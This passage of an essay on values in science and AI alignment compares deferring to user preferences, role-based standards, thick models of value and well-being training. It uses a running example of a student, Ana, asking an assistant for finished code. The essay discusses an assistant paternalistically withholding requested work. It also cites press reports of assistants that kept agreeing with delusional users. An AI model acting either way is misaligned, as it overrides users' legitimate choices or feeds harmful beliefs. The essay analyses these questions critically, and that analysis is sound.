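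Values also affect what scientists study and how much evidence they demand. For instance, we may accept that a drug causes heart attacks on rather little evidence, because ignoring a true warning would be very harmful. Alexandrova argues that mixed claims are different because their meaning depends on a value judgement. Even if researchers agreed on how much evidence to require, they would still have to decide what counts as well-being.

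In *Values in science*, Peters (2020) quotes two dangers that Alexandrova sees in mixed claims. *Inattention* occurs when researchers present a finding without noting the value judgement behind it, and so misuse the authority of science. *Imposition* occurs when they rely on a view of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject. Alexandrova would still keep mixed claims in science, and proposes that researchers can make them objective by making explicit the value judgements in their methods and measures, checking whether those judgements survive disagreement, and consulting the relevant parties.

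### Does this assistant help students?

We can try these rules on the company's claim. Suppose it compares a class that used the assistant for a term with a similar class that did not:

| Measure | With the assistant | Without it | What the measure treats as help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assignments finished on time | 90% | 75% | Getting work done |
| Average score on an unaided test | 62 | 68 | Learning to work alone |
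| Students satisfied with the course | 80% | 65% | Winning students' approval |

If the company looks only at assignments, it can truthfully say that students finished more of them. When it says that the assistant *helps* students, it is also judging that finishing assignments is what matters, and it should say so openly. It also made value judgements when it chose to measure the results after a term rather than a year, and to average them over the class, although the assistant may have helped some students and held others back.

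The company should then check whether these judgements are controversial. If the assistant had improved all three results, a tutor who cares about skill and a student who cares about deadlines could agree that it helped without settling their dispute. But the test scores fell, so they can't agree, and the company should drop the general claim and report the three results separately.

Consulting people may show that the measures need to change. Students with paid jobs may explain that they will have to leave the course if they hand work in late. Teachers of the next course may say that students who can't debug alone fall behind. A student with dyslexia may object to the unaided test because she will always have software to help her read code. But the company still has to decide whom to consult, and people may go on disagreeing after hearing each other out. They could all agree that the class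 finished more work but scored lower on the test, and still disagree about whether the assistant had helped.

Peters thinks scientists can deal with both dangers by making the claim conditional, a method he finds in the philosopher Ernest Nagel. The company would say, "If help means finishing assignments on time, this assistant helps students." Anyone can accept this claim without accepting that definition of help.

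Alexandrova objects that scientists would still have to choose which definitions to use, because the public doesn't agree on one and there are too many to test them all. She makes a similar point in a blog post, *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, saying that even scientists who only look for general patterns must choose which of people's evaluations to count. She argues that leaving the choice to philosophers or democratic decision-makers would waste what scientists have learned about values. For example, psychologists who have seen what growing up in an institution does to orphans have good reason to count attachment as part of a child's well-being. Peters replies that researchers could report how many people accept each definition, and that philosophers and politicians who did their job properly would listen to the psychologists.

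The conditional method deals well with inattention, because everyone can see the definition, but it does less to prevent imposition. A company could publish ten careful conditional claims about assignments and none about unaided tests, and schools might buy the assistant on that basis. This would be harder if the company had to consult students and teachers before choosing the measures. A school also can't rely on conditional claims alone, because it has to act on some view of what its students need.

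### Deferring to preferences

Companies make the same kind of choice when they train an assistant. The simplest policy is to defer to users, but a company that does this still has to decide what to defer to. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, distinguishes several options, including a person's instructions, her intentions, the preferences her behaviour reveals, and the preferences she would have if she were rational and informed. Suppose Ana types "stop this error". The assistant could follow her instruction literally by deleting the feature that causes the error, but she intended to keep the feature. If she usually accepts finished code, her behaviour reveals a preference for it, though she might prefer a hint if she knew how little she would remember.

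Researchers seem to have settled on preferences without much discussion. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on "value alignment", the attempt to make AI systems act according to human values. The reviewers gathered 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite any of four influential papers, and kept those they judged to be about the subject. In their assessment, 82 per cent of the 94 treated preferences as a stand-in for values, and 9 per cent treated principles as the basis of values. They also found that 79 per cent neither defined nor described what they meant by values, and 91 per cent did not refer to any specific group whose values an AI system should follow.

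These figures are less reliable than they look. Two of the researchers read each paper, and they agreed 85.5 per cent of the time on the question of preferences or principles. But when most papers fall into one category, two readers will often agree by chance. On measures that allow for this, their agreement was only 0.467 (Cohen's kappa) and 0.373 (Krippendorff's alpha). Smart and colleagues report average agreement of around 85 per cent across all questions, but the figures they list for 15 questions average about 70 per cent.

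The sample is also skewed towards work on preferences, because three of the four starting papers are about training AI systems on human preferences or feedback, and researchers who cite them are likely to use the same methods. The 82 per cent figure therefore describes one large line of research up to 2024 and may not hold for alignment research as a whole.

Preferences are at least the user's own, and developers can collect them cheaply. Their popularity doesn't show that using them is a mistake, but Gabriel raises more serious objections. People sometimes prefer what harms them, as in addiction, and some preferences are malicious or concern how other people should live. A person can know all the facts and still want to hurt himself or somebody else, so informing people doesn't necessarily solve these problems.

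### Standards suited to a role

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace preferences with standards suited to the assistant's role. They point out that developers usually ask the raters who help to train assistants whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful, not what they want for their own lives. The raters are therefore judging it as a response of a certain kind, much as someone might judge a knife. On this view, developers are already training assistants to meet standards, and the raters' choices are evidence of what those standards require.

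A program with a narrow task should meet the standards for that task, while a general assistant should meet the ideal of a good assistant. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a good assistant does not assume it knows for certain what a person wants. When the person faces a hard choice, it helps them understand their options without pretending to know which is best. It puts their values ahead of their immediate requests where appropriate, and lets those values change without manipulating them. It also respects other people, and may refuse to harm them.

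This is a good description, but parts of it can conflict. An assistant that respects Ana's freedom to choose will give her the code, but one that gives priority to what she values might hold it back. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues leave such cases open and say society will have to decide collectively what the ideal requires.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have everyone with a stake in an AI system negotiate its standards. The result could differ from what a majority wants. For instance, most users might enjoy an assistant that generates copyrighted stories, but the copyright owners could have a veto. If people can't agree, and an assistant affects hardly anyone but its user, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see little harm in letting each person use one that follows her own goals.

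An assistant's role can also give it some authority. If Ana opens a program described as a tutor, she has accepted that it may start with hints. She doesn't accept this by opening a general assistant, even if both programs use the same model and have the same evidence about how she learns.

### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) worry that companies and markets lose information about what users care about at successive steps. For example, a user wants meaningful connection, but the company counts "daily active users", and investors look at quarterly revenue.

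Edelman and colleagues think that writing values down isn't enough to solve this. They say that Anthropic's constitutional training method and OpenAI's Model Spec state values in ordinary language without any account of how values are structured. They imagine a student asking for answers to a take-home exam. An assistant told to "be helpful to users" might give the answers so that the student passes, refuse so that he learns, or explain the concepts without answering.

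If the company adds nothing to the instruction, it leaves the model to decide what counts as helping. If it adds that the assistant should only explain concepts during exams, it makes that decision itself. It could also tell the assistant to do whatever the student asks, but the student has no authority to waive his college's rules. The criticism is therefore strongest against brief slogans. Edelman and colleagues exempt law from it, which has precedents, procedures for interpretation and duties attached to roles. A company that ranked its principles, gave its reasons and worked through difficult cases would provide some of the same structure.

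Their alternative is *thick models of value*, which restrict what can count as a value, much as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence. A model might count only what is part of living well, which would exclude acquiring wealth merely as a means to something else. It might also require people to be able to justify a value to others, or to show that it corrects an error in a value they held before.

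In one project that Edelman and colleagues describe, researchers asked people how ChatGPT should help a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. To avoid collecting slogans like "pro-life" and "pro-choice", they asked participants what they would pay attention to when choosing their words, such as whether a reply was kind or supportive. People who disagree about abortion may be able to agree about that. But someone who believes that abortion is killing may say that he would pay attention to the killing, and that the researchers have changed the subject. The designers' rules for telling a value from a slogan are not neutral between him and his opponents.

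Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that thick models are mostly theoretical and have few implementations. A good one might record that Ana wants to learn because she wants to rely on herself, which would distinguish that aim from a passing impulse. But she may want the free evening because she promised to spend it with her sister. The model would then contain two real values, and someone would still have to choose between them.

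### Training for well-being

In *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should aim directly at users' long-term good. They would keep users' immediate preferences as the goal for tasks like coding and summarising. For relationships, hard decisions and personal goals, they want companies to offer at least one widely accessible, optional mode trained and evaluated for long-term well-being.

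Anderson and colleagues give the example of someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. The answer "They're probably just busy" is comforting and may well be true, but hearing it repeatedly over several weeks can stop the person from facing her situation honestly. Developers who compare single replies would not notice this, so the researchers propose following up with consenting users days or weeks later to measure things such as regret and progress towards their goals.

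They propose that the user choose whether the assistant acts as a *concierge*, which does what she asks, a *collaborator*, which thinks with her, or a *coach*, which challenges her. A coach must briefly explain its objections by citing her stated goals or the evidence, and she can overrule it. This would suit Ana, whose request involves both coding and personal goals, which they treat as separate categories. She could choose the coach for her coursework and the concierge when she just needs something to work.

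Anderson and colleagues recognise that critics will call this paternalistic. They reply that users choose the mode, can see its reasons and can leave it, though they admit that defaults, labels and interface design still steer people. Even when users choose the mode, developers still have to decide what to measure. A coach built to increase life satisfaction may encourage contentment, one built to increase achievement may encourage ambition, and one built to reduce regret could end up persuading people that they chose well.

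Anderson and colleagues argue for such a mode but don't test one, so we don't know whether it would improve anyone's life. They cite research by Luettgau and colleagues, who found that people readily follow personal advice from AI without becoming better off. That finding is a reason to try a different aim in training, but it doesn't show that the new aim would work.

### Fair principles despite disagreement

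Under each of these proposals, somebody has to decide which preferences, standards, kinds of value or measures to use. Gabriel argues that whoever decides should look for principles that people can accept as fair while continuing to disagree about morality, rather than try to find the true moral theory and build it into AI. Even if they found the true theory, they could not expect to persuade everyone else, because reasonable people hold different beliefs about how to live. Building it into AI would then impose their values on people who reject them.

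Gabriel considers three ways to find such principles. One is to look for principles, such as human rights, that people already accept for different reasons. Another is to ask which principles people would choose behind John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", where they don't know their own moral beliefs or their position in society. The third is to combine people's views by voting or a similar procedure.

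Existing agreement on AI ethics may be shallow. Gabriel cites Jobin and colleagues, who reviewed 84 documents on AI ethics and found convergence on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. But the documents differed substantially on what these principles mean and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share of the documents, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia were underrepresented.

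The veil of ignorance gives more definite guidance about assistants. People who didn't know whether they would turn out to be Ana or Ben would reject a rule that everyone must start with a hint. They would probably want the assistant to be honest with them and to let them overrule it. They might also want some protection in case they turned out to be in a crisis. It is harder to say how much independence they would give up for that protection, since they wouldn't know how much they value independence. Gabriel suggests only tentatively that people behind the veil would insist on opportunities for human control.

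A fair procedure can give a rule authority without making it right about what helps Ana. Her college could hold an open vote on whether to allow finished code, and she might have reason to obey the result even if it was bad for her.

### How far the user's authority should go

The best case for leaving decisions to Ana is that she usually knows more about her aims than the company does, and she bears most of the consequences of her choices. This holds even if she is sometimes wrong about what helps her. A bad company policy, by contrast, may affect millions of people at once. The company also isn't neutral, since, as Anderson and colleagues point out, it may earn more when people keep using the assistant, even if they would be better off using it less. If Ana's mistakes gave the company authority over her, it could use that authority to keep her as a customer.

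Ana's authority has limits. Gabriel cites John Stuart Mill's *harm principle*, which says that people should be free to act as they wish unless they would harm someone else. The burglar can't make safe-breaking acceptable by saying that it is good for him. Ana's authority also doesn't extend to the facts, so the assistant shouldn't tell her that finished code taught her to debug when it didn't.

Her own earlier decision can limit her too. Suppose on Monday she told the assistant not to give her any finished code until Friday, and on Wednesday she demands some. If the assistant reminds her of Monday's instruction and makes her wait ten minutes, it is applying her own earlier judgement, not an outsider's view of what is good for her. People do something similar when they put an alarm clock across the room. But she needs a way to override the instruction, because her college may have moved the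 deadline to Wednesday night.

The hardest cases involve people who can't judge well at the time, such as young children or someone who is losing touch with reality. Anderson and colleagues describe press reports of users who became delusional and lost sleep while the assistant kept agreeing with them. Deferring to such a person's present wishes can do serious harm. But a company that tries to identify these users from their messages will sometimes be wrong, and may treat an eccentric novelist as mentally ill. So it has reason to start with measures that do little harm if it is wrong, such as questioning the belief, slowing the conversation down, or encouraging the user to talk to someone they trust.

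None of these limits applies when Ana uses a general assistant on an ordinary evening. The assistant can remind her that she wanted to practise and tell her what she is likely to forget. If she still wants the finished code, it should give it to her, even if her tutor is right that the hint would do her more good.
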